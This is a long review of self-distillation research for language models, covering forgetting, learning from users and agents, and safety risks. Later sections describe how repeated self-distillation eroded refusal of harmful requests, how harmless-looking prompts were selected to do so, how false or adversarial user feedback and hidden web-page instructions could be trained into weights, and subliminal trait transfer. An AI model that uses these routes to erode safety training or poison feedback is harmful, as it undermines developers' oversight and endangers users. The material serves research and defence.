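*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-distillation keeps working when each student becomes the next teacher. The models acted in two text-based environments, one with household tasks and one with crafting. After each cycle, the updated model collected new experience, and summaries of that experience became the next self-teacher's context. The researchers compared an offline version of SDPO with OEL, an earlier method built for repeated cycles. The table shows the share of unfamiliar household tasks that Qwen3-8B completed, starting from 57.0%.

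| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |
| OEL | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Across two model sizes and three sets of tasks, OEL ended below its first-cycle score in all six combinations and SDPO did so in five, probably because the teachers got worse. When Jin and colleagues gave the Qwen3-4B model from each cycle the same tasks and helpful context, its success rate fell from cycle to cycle. Training at first improved the model's performance without the context, but nothing in the loss preserved its ability to use the context.

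ReSAIL adds a retention term, which keeps the student's predictions close to the current teacher's when the student is given the context. It also trains mainly on the steps where the context changes the teacher's predictions most. In tests with OEL and Qwen3-4B, choosing those steps gave a large gain in the first cycle. By the third cycle, that gain had mostly disappeared on familiar tasks and completely disappeared on unfamiliar ones. The retention term alone gave little at first, but scores then rose in each later cycle. A single round of training would have shown only the benefit of choosing steps.

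Gains have therefore continued for only three or four rounds, and only with outside feedback in each round, either from an environment that responds to the model's actions or from a program that grades its answers. Even in SDPO, where tests supply new information throughout, letting the teacher improve added little. Song and colleagues found that without outside answers, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models from seven to 72 billion parameters. U-OPSD and the Apple method have each worked for one round, but neither study tests whether the improved model would gain from another. These experiments also measure only ability, and repeated rounds can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

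## Learning from demonstrations, users and deployed products

Most of the experiments so far used questions whose answers a program can check. Companies also want models to learn a customer's procedures, recent facts or habits that users prefer, without losing existing abilities. The usual method is ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers word for word. Self-distillation has mostly done better than ordinary fine-tuning, but its results against GRPO are mixed.

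### New skills from demonstrations

In SDFT, the self-teacher is given a demonstration of a good response. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one skill at a time, then tested it on that skill and on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. The model averaged 65.5% on those six benchmarks before training.

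| Skill | New skill: before | New skill: fine-tuning | New skill: SDFT | Old benchmarks: fine-tuning | Old benchmarks: SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

On average, SDFT learned more than fine-tuning and forgot much less, but it still lost some abilities. After chemistry training, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with fine-tuning.

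Fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of the examples. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning shortened its responses by 29% and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%. The self-teacher saw the same answers but still reasoned in its usual way, and the student learned from the teacher's predictions instead of the answers.

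SDFT also kept its lead in pass@k for k up to 128. This suggests a real gain in skill, whereas OPSD in mathematics mostly made models more reliable. As with SDPO, the results depended on model size. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points better with seven billion parameters and seven points better with fourteen billion.

### New facts

The same researchers tried to teach the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. They used Wikipedia articles and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. The self-teacher saw both the article and the answer. After SDFT, the student answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on the answers and 91% for a model without this training that had the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as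 which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%.

So self-distillation can add new information to a model's weights. All of that information came from the articles and GPT-5's answers. When the self-teacher was given only the articles, the student's accuracy dropped to 75%.

### Does self-distillation prevent forgetting?

There is a theoretical reason to expect less forgetting than with fine-tuning. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a simplified model that produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour otherwise. If the two kinds of output don't overlap, the loss for fine-tuning on new examples is

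log[1 / (1 − β)] + a term that does not depend on β

The fine-tuning loss is lowest at β = 0, where β is the probability that the model gives to the old behaviour. Dropping that behaviour therefore always lowers the loss, even if the model already performs it perfectly. Reverse KL towards a target that contains the old behaviour with probability α is lowest at β = α, so the old behaviour survives. SDFT also provably preserves it if the demonstrator is strong enough, but the proof assumes that the target still contains the old behaviour. A self-teacher starts out with that behaviour, but may lose it if its weights follow those of a student that is forgetting.

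In the SDPO programming trial, the models also took four tests unrelated to the training problems, covering instruction-following, hard user requests, creative writing and general knowledge. Their average score was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO and 41.8 after GRPO. SDPO therefore caused slightly less forgetting than GRPO, though the 0.6-point difference is small, and it also taught the models more of the training task.

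Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% in mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four stages, its mathematics score was 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9% to 9.9%. When the teacher's weights instead moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each step, the model collapsed after the third stage and its scores stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

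Several differences could explain the conflict. The programming trial had one training task, while Wang and colleagues' had four, so errors could accumulate from one task to the next. Wang and colleagues also gave SDPO ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per step. SDPO's published settings for programming use the lower rate. An equal learning rate might have narrowed the gap, although Kim and colleagues found that it only slowed SDPO's damage to mathematics. A high rate isn't enough to cause such losses, since SDFT kept its earlier skills through three tasks in a row at rates between half and five times the one Wang and colleagues used for SDPO.

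The results also depend on which tests are used. When Wang and colleagues trained on only one task, SDPO left general knowledge within about two points of its starting level, much as in the programming trial. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all eight SDPO runs lost between 1.3 and 7.1 points of accuracy, while GRPO lost at most 0.7.

Some of the apparent forgetting in mathematics may come from changes in answer length. Training on science alone raised the AIME score to 55.6%, almost as much as training on mathematics did, so the model can't have gained those points by learning mathematics. It more likely gained them by giving shorter answers that finished within the token limit. Answer length doesn't explain the fall in tool use.

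Wang and colleagues also prove that a student that matches its self-teacher moves at least as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, as the smallest change that would make it equally accurate. Suppose a model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.1 each and a wrong one 0.8, and training should make it right 60% of the time. The smallest change is to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which is 0.38 nats from the original. A self-teacher that has seen the first answer might prefer (0.55, 0.05, 0.4), which is right just as often but 0.63 nats away. Wang and colleagues assume from earlier experiments, but do not prove, that a student that moves further also forgets more.

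They found two partial remedies. The first was to move the teacher's weights partway toward the student's every ten steps and freeze them in between. The average after mathematics training was then 71.8%, compared with 65.3% when the teacher moved 5% of the way at every step. The second was to average the trained and original weights, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on GPQA but lost some of the gain in mathematics.

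### Instructions and written experience

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a student on its own outputs, minimizing the reverse KL divergence to a teacher with a longer prompt. The framework also allows a larger teacher, but in the experiments below the teacher was a frozen copy of the student.

In one experiment, a model solved problems, wrote down lessons from its solutions without being told whether those solutions were correct, and collected the lessons into a long prompt. Training then moved the effect of that prompt into the weights. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics was 75.0% at first, 77.6% with the lessons in its prompt, and 79.7% after training, with the lessons removed. Off-policy context distillation reached 78.5%. In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, a much smaller model improved from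 6.3% to 26.5%. Selecting the lessons that helped most on graded practice games raised the result to 38.3%.

A second experiment distilled instructions that an automatic method had optimised for medical questions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% without the instructions, 66.4% with them and 76.3% after training. The loss didn't use correct answers, so the model probably gained the extra ten points by more consistently applying what the instructions already brought out.

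*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (OEL, 2026) builds on this method by repeatedly collecting and distilling experience. In Jin and colleagues' tests, OEL's final scores were lower than its first-cycle scores.

### Learning from a stronger agent's actions

Companies often hide the reasoning of their best agents but show the agents' actions. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, asked whether a model can learn from the actions alone. They collected successful runs by DeepSeek-chat-v3.1 and gave the self-teacher either the full list of tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a hint the student model wrote after reading the run.

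One of their two methods is also called OPSD but differs from Zhao and colleagues' version, because it includes a reward for success:

J = E[R] − β · KL(student ‖ self-teacher)

Penaloza and colleagues' main method, π-Distill, has the self-teacher write the runs and trains both roles at once. It rewards the self-teacher for success and penalizes it for moving away from the student, so the self-teacher has to learn to use the information in ways the student can follow. They added the self-teacher's training because smaller models often made poor use of the information at first.

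The tests involved planning trips and serving customers of an online shop. π-Distill beat the standard approach, which is to fine-tune on the stronger model's full reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning. OPSD beat it only in some settings. The student still depends on a stronger model here, as in classical distillation, though that model never supplies probabilities.

### Composer 2.5

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, used self-distillation in a model it released in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the problem was that reinforcement learning gives a single reward at the end of a run that can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" message, but it may then make hundreds of valid calls and still succeed, so the final reward barely reflects the mistake.

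Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. With the hint, the model assigned less probability to the wrong tool and more to a valid one. Training moved the student towards these probabilities for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continued over the whole run. Cursor also used hints to change the model's coding style and communication.

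This design avoids some of the problems seen with OPSD. A hint about one turn can't change the model's predictions elsewhere in the run, and the reward still penalises runs that fail. Also, if the agent already had the list of tools, as the word "reminder" suggests, the student could have made the same choice without the hint.

Cursor disclosed the training step and the starting model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It did not say how it finds the mistakes, whether people or models write the hints, or how much of the training used hints. Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2, but Cursor also made the reinforcement learning tasks harder and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It has not published a comparison that removes only the hints, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. The release does show that Cursor found the method practical for training a commercial model.

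### Learning from users' replies

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses that message as the privileged context for SDPO. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, the self-teacher gives lower probability to words like "Hey" and "Quick" in the original draft, and the student learns to avoid them in work emails. After an unrelated message, such as a question about multiplication, the probabilities barely change, so the student learns almost nothing.

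They trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, selected because users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five measures, which included creative writing and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges the answers, but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and programming requests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B made smaller gains and lost 0.6 points on the difficult requests.

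OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so this training was off-policy. Copying those answers can't explain the gains, because ordinary fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

The method can also adapt a model to one person's preferences. In one test, Qwen3-8B played a user who preferred short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B was also the judge, so the test shows only that training satisfied the simulated user. Real people may react differently.

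### Agents that learn from their own past runs

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, a paper from Meta, removed the user as well. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 200 tasks once each. The self-teacher then scored every action again, with four kinds of added context:

- what happened later in the same run
- the agent's own note on where it went wrong
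- lessons the agent had written from earlier successes and failures
- two past runs on similar tasks

Qwen3-8B's success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 62.9% to 76.6%, compared with 75.5% for GRPO. It rose from 15.6% to 23.4% on simulated science tasks, but only from 35.4% to 37.9% on search questions. When a known correct run replaced the added context, the model reached 70.1% on the household tasks and 3.0% on the science tasks. With the larger Qwen3-14B, a known correct run did better than the added context on the household tasks (82.5% versus 79.6%), but again reached only 3.0% on the science tasks.

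The loop used outside signals, although the weight updates used no reward. In the household and science tasks, the environment's report of success determined which past runs could serve as examples. A benchmark score also determined when to stop updating the teacher.

The second check proved important in a test on the household tasks. With a frozen teacher, the student's success rate never exceeded 68.2%. With a teacher that matched the latest student in every round, it reached 78.5% in round three and 80.3% in round seven, then fell to 76.2%, 39.4% and finally zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore freeze the teacher at its best version once the score drops. They ran each setup only once, but training stayed successful for longer than the three or four rounds in earlier studies, although nearly all of the gain came in the first three.

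### How bad feedback can enter the weights

Because training follows the added text whether it is right or wrong, it matters who writes that text and what removes mistakes from it.

| Setting | Who writes the added text | Check on the text |
|---|---|---|
| SDFT, chemistry | GPT-4o | The final answer must be right |
| On-policy context distillation, mathematics | The model, from its own solutions | None, or a test on graded problems |
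| π-Distill | DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, or the student summarising its runs | The original run must succeed |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor does not say | Cursor does not say |
| User conversations | Users | None, or selection of conversations that contain feedback |
| Retrospective distillation | The agent and its environment | A success signal or similar filter, for past examples only |

Suppose a model correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user replies that it is Sydney. If the reply lowers the model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.60, the advantage is log(0.60/0.95) = −0.46, and training makes the right answer less likely for everyone who uses those weights. If the reply barely changes the probability, there is almost no update. The damage therefore depends on how much false corrections shift the model's predictions and how many users make the same one.

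Users could also do this deliberately. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt for interpreting feedback, so that it can discount a request to mislead people, for example. Selecting conversations in which users express dissatisfaction does not protect against manipulation, because a manipulative complaint also expresses dissatisfaction.

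An agent that writes its own feedback can mislead itself. Qiu and Agarwal found that models often miss errors in an attempt even when given the solution, and an agent writing a note about its own mistake doesn't have the solution. Outsiders can also influence the feedback, because the later part of a run can include web pages and tool output. Hidden instructions on a web page normally affect only the run in which an agent reads them, but if the page becomes part of the self-teacher's context, training could carry their effect into later runs that never visit the page.

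## Experiments in which repeated rounds made safe models comply with harmful requests

Self-distillation can make a model less safe even when the feedback is neither false nor hostile. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two models on their own answers to harmful requests. At first, the models refused these requests or answered them safely. The self-teacher's prompt contained one addition, such as the word "Excellent". After repeated rounds, both models complied with more than 90% of the harmful requests in a separate test. The researchers call this *progressive misalignment* because the unsafe behaviour increased gradually during training.

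### Training on refusals

The two models were Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 20 harmful requests for the training set, on subjects such as weapons, violence and hacking. Qwen3 mostly refused them in a single sentence, while Phi-4 often offered an alternative, such as a baking-soda volcano instead of a bomb.

The self-teacher saw each request with one of three fixed cues: "Excellent", "I like Owls" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request". In tests before training, "Excellent" and "I like Owls" left the models' compliance with harmful requests unchanged or lowered it, and the control lowered it sharply.

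The experiments used both off-policy and on-policy training. In the off-policy runs, the self-teacher generated the answers with the cue in its prompt. In the on-policy runs, the student generated them, and the self-teacher's prompt included the cue after each answer, as if it were a user's reply. Each update used one request and one answer, and the updated model served as both student and self-teacher for the next update. No program checked the answers, and the loss contained no reward.

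The researchers tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, neither of which included the 20 used in training. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests and measures how often a model complies. StrongREJECT has 313 and scores how harmful each answer is, from 0 to 100%.

Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. With the remark about owls, Phi-4 reached 89%. On-policy training had a smaller effect, raising compliance to 47–57% with "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen3 with the owl remark. The control cue did not raise compliance with either kind of training.

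The trained models did as well as before on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and length. A developer who tested only abilities like these would not have noticed that the models had become more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Two further runs show that the repetition matters and that the safe answers don't cause the problem by themselves. Compliance fell slightly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the initial self-teacher's 20 safe answers, and it did not rise when they ran off-policy self-distillation with the teacher frozen at the start. Both runs were comparisons for off-policy training with "Excellent", so they don't show whether freezing the teacher would also prevent the rise in on-policy training, the form that SDPO, OPSD and SDFT use.

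The effect was larger in larger models. The researchers repeated the off-policy run with "Excellent" on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model became slightly safer, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. They attribute this to in-context learning, because a cue changes a larger model's predictions more, which gives the student more to learn. Hübotter and colleagues gave the same explanation when SDPO worked better on larger models. Small models also comply more often before training, so their compliance has less room to rise. The 14-billion-parameter model had already gained 66 points on SORRY-Bench in the main experiment, so the effect may level off at that size as compliance approaches 100%.

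### Praise from a simulated user

A fixed cue is artificial feedback, so in a second experiment Qwen3-8B played a user with one of two personalities, an engaged learner or a practical person who valued usefulness. This simulated user was instructed to accept refusals and never press for an answer. In on-policy training it praised what the student had written, and in off-policy training it stated a style preference before the answer. Qwen3-14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. Its StrongREJECT score rose from about 11% to as much as 41%, with the engaged learner.

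This feedback contained no information about safety, because the simulated user had to respond positively to every answer. It praised the early refusals and would have praised a harmful answer too. The off-policy messages also asked for clear and useful explanations, so an explanation fit the stated preference better than a refusal did.

The set-up resembles Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for learning from users' replies, but that method was trained on real conversations that contained complaints and requests for changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result is a reason to check during training whether such systems still refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't show that real users would have the same effect.

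### Harmless training prompts

The researchers also replaced some of the 20 harmful requests with random harmless ones, such as how many days a leap year has, and kept "Excellent" as the cue. They then trained on harmless prompts alone. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench.

| Training prompts | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
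| (before training) | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |
| Harmless only, selected as risky | 83% | 53% | 70% | 70% |
| Harmless only, selected as safe | 28% | 23% | 55% | 47% |

Five harmful requests among 20 were enough to greatly increase compliance with harmful requests in three of the four cases. In the fourth, on-policy training of Qwen3, the model became safer. The learning rate and number of updates differed between runs, so the table does not cleanly measure how much each harmful request contributes.

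Training only on random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the researchers' preliminary runs. To find prompts that would, they ranked a large collection of harmless prompts by how much they expected training on each to favour unsafe answers over refusals. The ranking used answers from a model that was already misaligned. Training on the highest-ranked prompts raised compliance on SORRY-Bench for both Qwen3 and Phi-4. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3 reached 24% and Phi-4 reached 21% after off-policy training. With on-policy training, Phi-4's score rose from 4% to 18%, while Qwen3's showed no statistically significant increase.

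These runs show that training on a set of prompts can be unsafe even when a reviewer has read them and found nothing harmful. The researchers had to search for prompts that caused the effect, so the runs don't show that ordinary harmless data is likely to cause it.

The same ranking could in principle be used to filter prompts by keeping only those with the lowest scores. Training on these prompts made Qwen3 slightly safer, but it roughly doubled Phi-4's compliance with harmful requests. The Phi-4 result is also hard to reconcile with the preliminary result, since a random set of prompts should be riskier than those ranked safest. Either the ranking is unreliable for Phi-4, or random harmless prompts are less safe for that model than the preliminary runs suggested.

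### How small changes could add up

The proposed explanation is that small changes accumulate over repeated rounds. The cue makes the self-teacher's predictions differ slightly from the student's, and training moves the student's predictions toward the self-teacher's. The next self-teacher has the student's new weights and the same cue, so its predictions differ from the student's again. If these differences are in the same direction each round, the changes to the student add up.

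Invented numbers can illustrate how fast this can happen. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and the cue adds 0.2 to the log-odds of compliance, log[p/(1 − p)]. Suppose also that the student fully learns this shift in every round, and that the cue then adds another 0.2.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 5% | 6% | 13% | 28% | 51% | 74% | 96% |

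With a frozen teacher, compliance would stop at 6%. Testing the cue on the original model therefore gives an upper bound on compliance after the first round, but not after 15 rounds. A moving-average teacher slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the teacher moves 5% of the way towards the student after each round, its log-odds of complying rise by 0.01 per round, and the student passes 50% compliance after about 275 rounds instead of 15.

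In line with this account, the KL divergence between the trained models' next-token predictions and the original model's grew with each pass through the training prompts, and was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. Qi and colleagues had earlier argued that safety training mostly affects those tokens. An answer that begins "I'm sorry" nearly always continues as a refusal, while one that begins by agreeing usually goes on to help, so a small change in the opening can change the whole answer. Many of Phi-4's safe answers already began with an offer of help, such as "I can help you understand how to secure your own accounts", which may have made the change easier.

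The account doesn't yet explain why compliance rose. When the researchers put "Excellent" in the original models' prompts, compliance stayed the same or fell. If training had only reproduced that effect, the models would have stayed as safe or become safer. The cue's effect may reverse as the weights change, or training on the opening words of a few answers may weaken refusal as a side effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and leave open which properties of a cue cause the problem.

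The drift doesn't stop at compliance. With enough further training, the models' answers become useless, for example by repeating the cue over and over.

### How far the result reaches

The models eventually break down, so the reported scores depend on when training stops. The researchers tested the models on separate validation questions after successive passes through the 20 prompts. They excluded any version that gave broken answers more than 5% of the time, then chose the one with the highest combined harm score. The reported scores are therefore roughly the worst before collapse, and a developer who stopped earlier would probably see a smaller change. But the choice of stopping point can't explain the whole effect, because harm scores didn't rise with the control cue under the same selection rule.

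Automated judges scored all the answers. A version of Mistral-7B judged whether answers on SORRY-Bench complied with the request, and Qwen3-14B, one of the two models under study, scored StrongREJECT. Results on the two tests can differ widely, because a model can stop refusing without giving much practical help. After off-policy training on the selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 complied with 83% of requests on SORRY-Bench but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT. In one published example, the trained Qwen3 was asked for a guide to killing a polar bear and recommended a broadsword and a helmet made from a wolf's skull. Other published answers read as serious plans for crimes.

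Neither model was very safe at the start. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench of 3.9% and 7.6% for the final versions of two seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, and 39.0% for the base model before safety training. The starting rates of 26% and 31% are closer to the base model's, although the comparison is rough because the responses were judged differently. A model with stronger safety training might need more rounds to become as unsafe, or might not drift at all.

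How the teacher is updated also limits how far the result applies. SDPO, OPSD and SDFT all avoid replacing the teacher with the latest student after every update, because doing so makes training less stable. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses self-distillation to strengthen refusal, freezes the teacher and leaves regular updates to future work. But developers have a reason to update the teacher, because doing so helped Zhou and colleagues' agents until performance collapsed.

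The training data were also unusual, since a commercial system would be unlikely to train repeatedly on 20 requests, most or all of them harmful, with the same word of praise. It would normally have some task to improve at, with tests or rewards for success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether safety would erode in the same way while a model was getting better at programming, but they did not test this. Their paper appeared in October 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply by early December.

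### Safety decline in other self-training systems

Experiments with other kinds of self-training suggest that rewarding a model for success at a task doesn't preserve its refusal of harmful requests. In Absolute-Zero, a model trains on programming problems it writes itself and is rewarded for both writing and solving them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared several Qwen2.5 models before and after this training, and all of them became less safe. When they repeated the training on two of the models and tested safety every ten steps, it declined gradually over 200 steps, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

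Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found a similar decline in three small instruction-tuned models trained with Absolute-Zero and a method based on GRPO. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps, with most of the loss in the first 200. By this measure, they started out much safer than Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did on SORRY-Bench, so the decline isn't limited to models that start out less safe. Liu and colleagues also identified the internal features most responsible for refusal, less than 2% of the total, and penalised changes to them during training. This preserved much more of the refusal behaviour with little loss of ability.

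*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this kind of loss "safety-property erosion", in which successive updates weaken a previously reliable constraint while task performance improves. But repetition may not be the only cause. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training on harmless mathematics or programming can be enough to make reasoning models reason their way around refusing harmful requests. Some of the decline that Shao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured could therefore come from any further training on reasoning, whether or not the model produced the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have better evidence on whether recursion is the cause, because their frozen-teacher run kept the cue and the prompts and removed only the recursion.

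Accumulated experience can weaken refusal even when the weights don't change. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-480B summaries of strategies from its own earlier programming work, and its refusal rate for risky programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat the summaries as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%. Several self-distillation methods for agents train this kind of experience into the weights. If the summaries have the same effect on a self-teacher, the student could learn to refuse less often even without them.

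Other experiments found little or no such drift. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to give harmful advice, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' output. Each new model started from the original weights, so only the text carried over. The traits mostly persisted or faded. A trait grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs that used documents instead of chat answers.

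When Roe and colleagues instead kept the weights from one cycle to the next and trained the model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's, traits often grew stronger in every cycle. Restarting from the original weights mostly prevented this. Their results and the frozen-teacher run suggest that the danger comes from changes accumulating over successive rounds, and that regularly returning to the original model is a simple defence. Doing so would also discard any abilities the model had gained, unless the new training data could restore them.

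Roe and colleagues started with a model that they had given a trait, as experiments on subliminal learning do, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with models that refused harmful requests. Roe and colleagues also found that stronger traits usually came with less coherent text, which they consider a natural deterrent. That deterrent appears weaker in progressive misalignment, since the models still did well in mathematics and instruction-following once they complied with most harmful requests.

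Self-training can also make a model safer. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately misaligned 108 models, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, without outside labels. The method most like off-policy self-distillation has the model improve a draft and then learn to give the improved answer directly. It reduced *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in a test or reward, in 80% of runs. But all seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training tends to remove bad behaviour that varies from sample to sample and strengthen bad behaviour that is consistent. They tested only one round, so their results don't show how these changes build up over repeated rounds.

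Measurement noise can create the appearance of a small decline in refusals or hide a real one. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers for three rounds. A test with ten harmful requests seemed to show a ten-point fall in refusals. With 50 requests, three repeats gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so the researchers conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. The changes of 60 points or more in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiment are far too large to be noise, but the first rounds of a slow drift would be hard to detect.

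In the illustration above, the first round raises compliance from 5% to 6%. A developer would need nearly 8,000 independent test questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. After ten rounds, compliance is 28%, and about 40 questions per model would be enough to detect the difference from the original. A developer who compares each model only with the one before it could therefore miss a decline in safety that a comparison with the original would reveal.

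## Hidden traits passed from teacher to student, and self-distillation used for safety training

Some of the training prompts that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used looked harmless to a reader but made models more willing to help with harmful requests. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a related effect, *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has nothing to do with that trait. In one experiment, they told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the numbers alone, and the copy became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

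The experiment closely resembles context distillation, because only the teacher's prompt contains the added line. The line's effect can evidently reach the student even through unrelated text.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about gradients. Let teacher and student both start from the same weights. A small training step towards the trait moves the teacher's weights by δ. This changes its outputs on any other input by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student then takes a step to match the teacher's outputs on that input. With a squared-error loss and step size η, its weights move by

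Δ = η JᵀJδ

The inner product of the two moves is

Δ · δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Since δ is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, any movement along it strengthens the trait in the student too, whatever the input was. KL divergence gives the same result for small steps.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for cats is a, and its output on number lists is a + b. The teacher's training raises a by 0.1, so its output on numbers rises by 0.1. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to match this output raises both weights by 0.05, so its preference for cats grows half as much as the teacher's. If the student started from a different model, its output on numbers might be b − a instead. Matching the teacher would then lower a and weaken the trait.

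Self-distillation meets the condition of shared starting weights because the self-teacher is a version of the student. However, the derivation assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, and a self-teacher may differ from the student only in its prompt. The evidence for that case comes from experiments like the one with cats.

The argument also covers only one training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a longer run with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had three spare outputs that the teacher's training did not use. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. Afterwards it recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

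The student's gradient was almost perpendicular to the one that would have taught it to recognise digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Even an overlap this small can change a model's behaviour over a whole training run. The overlap was positive on 78% of steps, and when the researchers removed it, the student's digit accuracy fell to 10%, although it matched the spare outputs as well as before.

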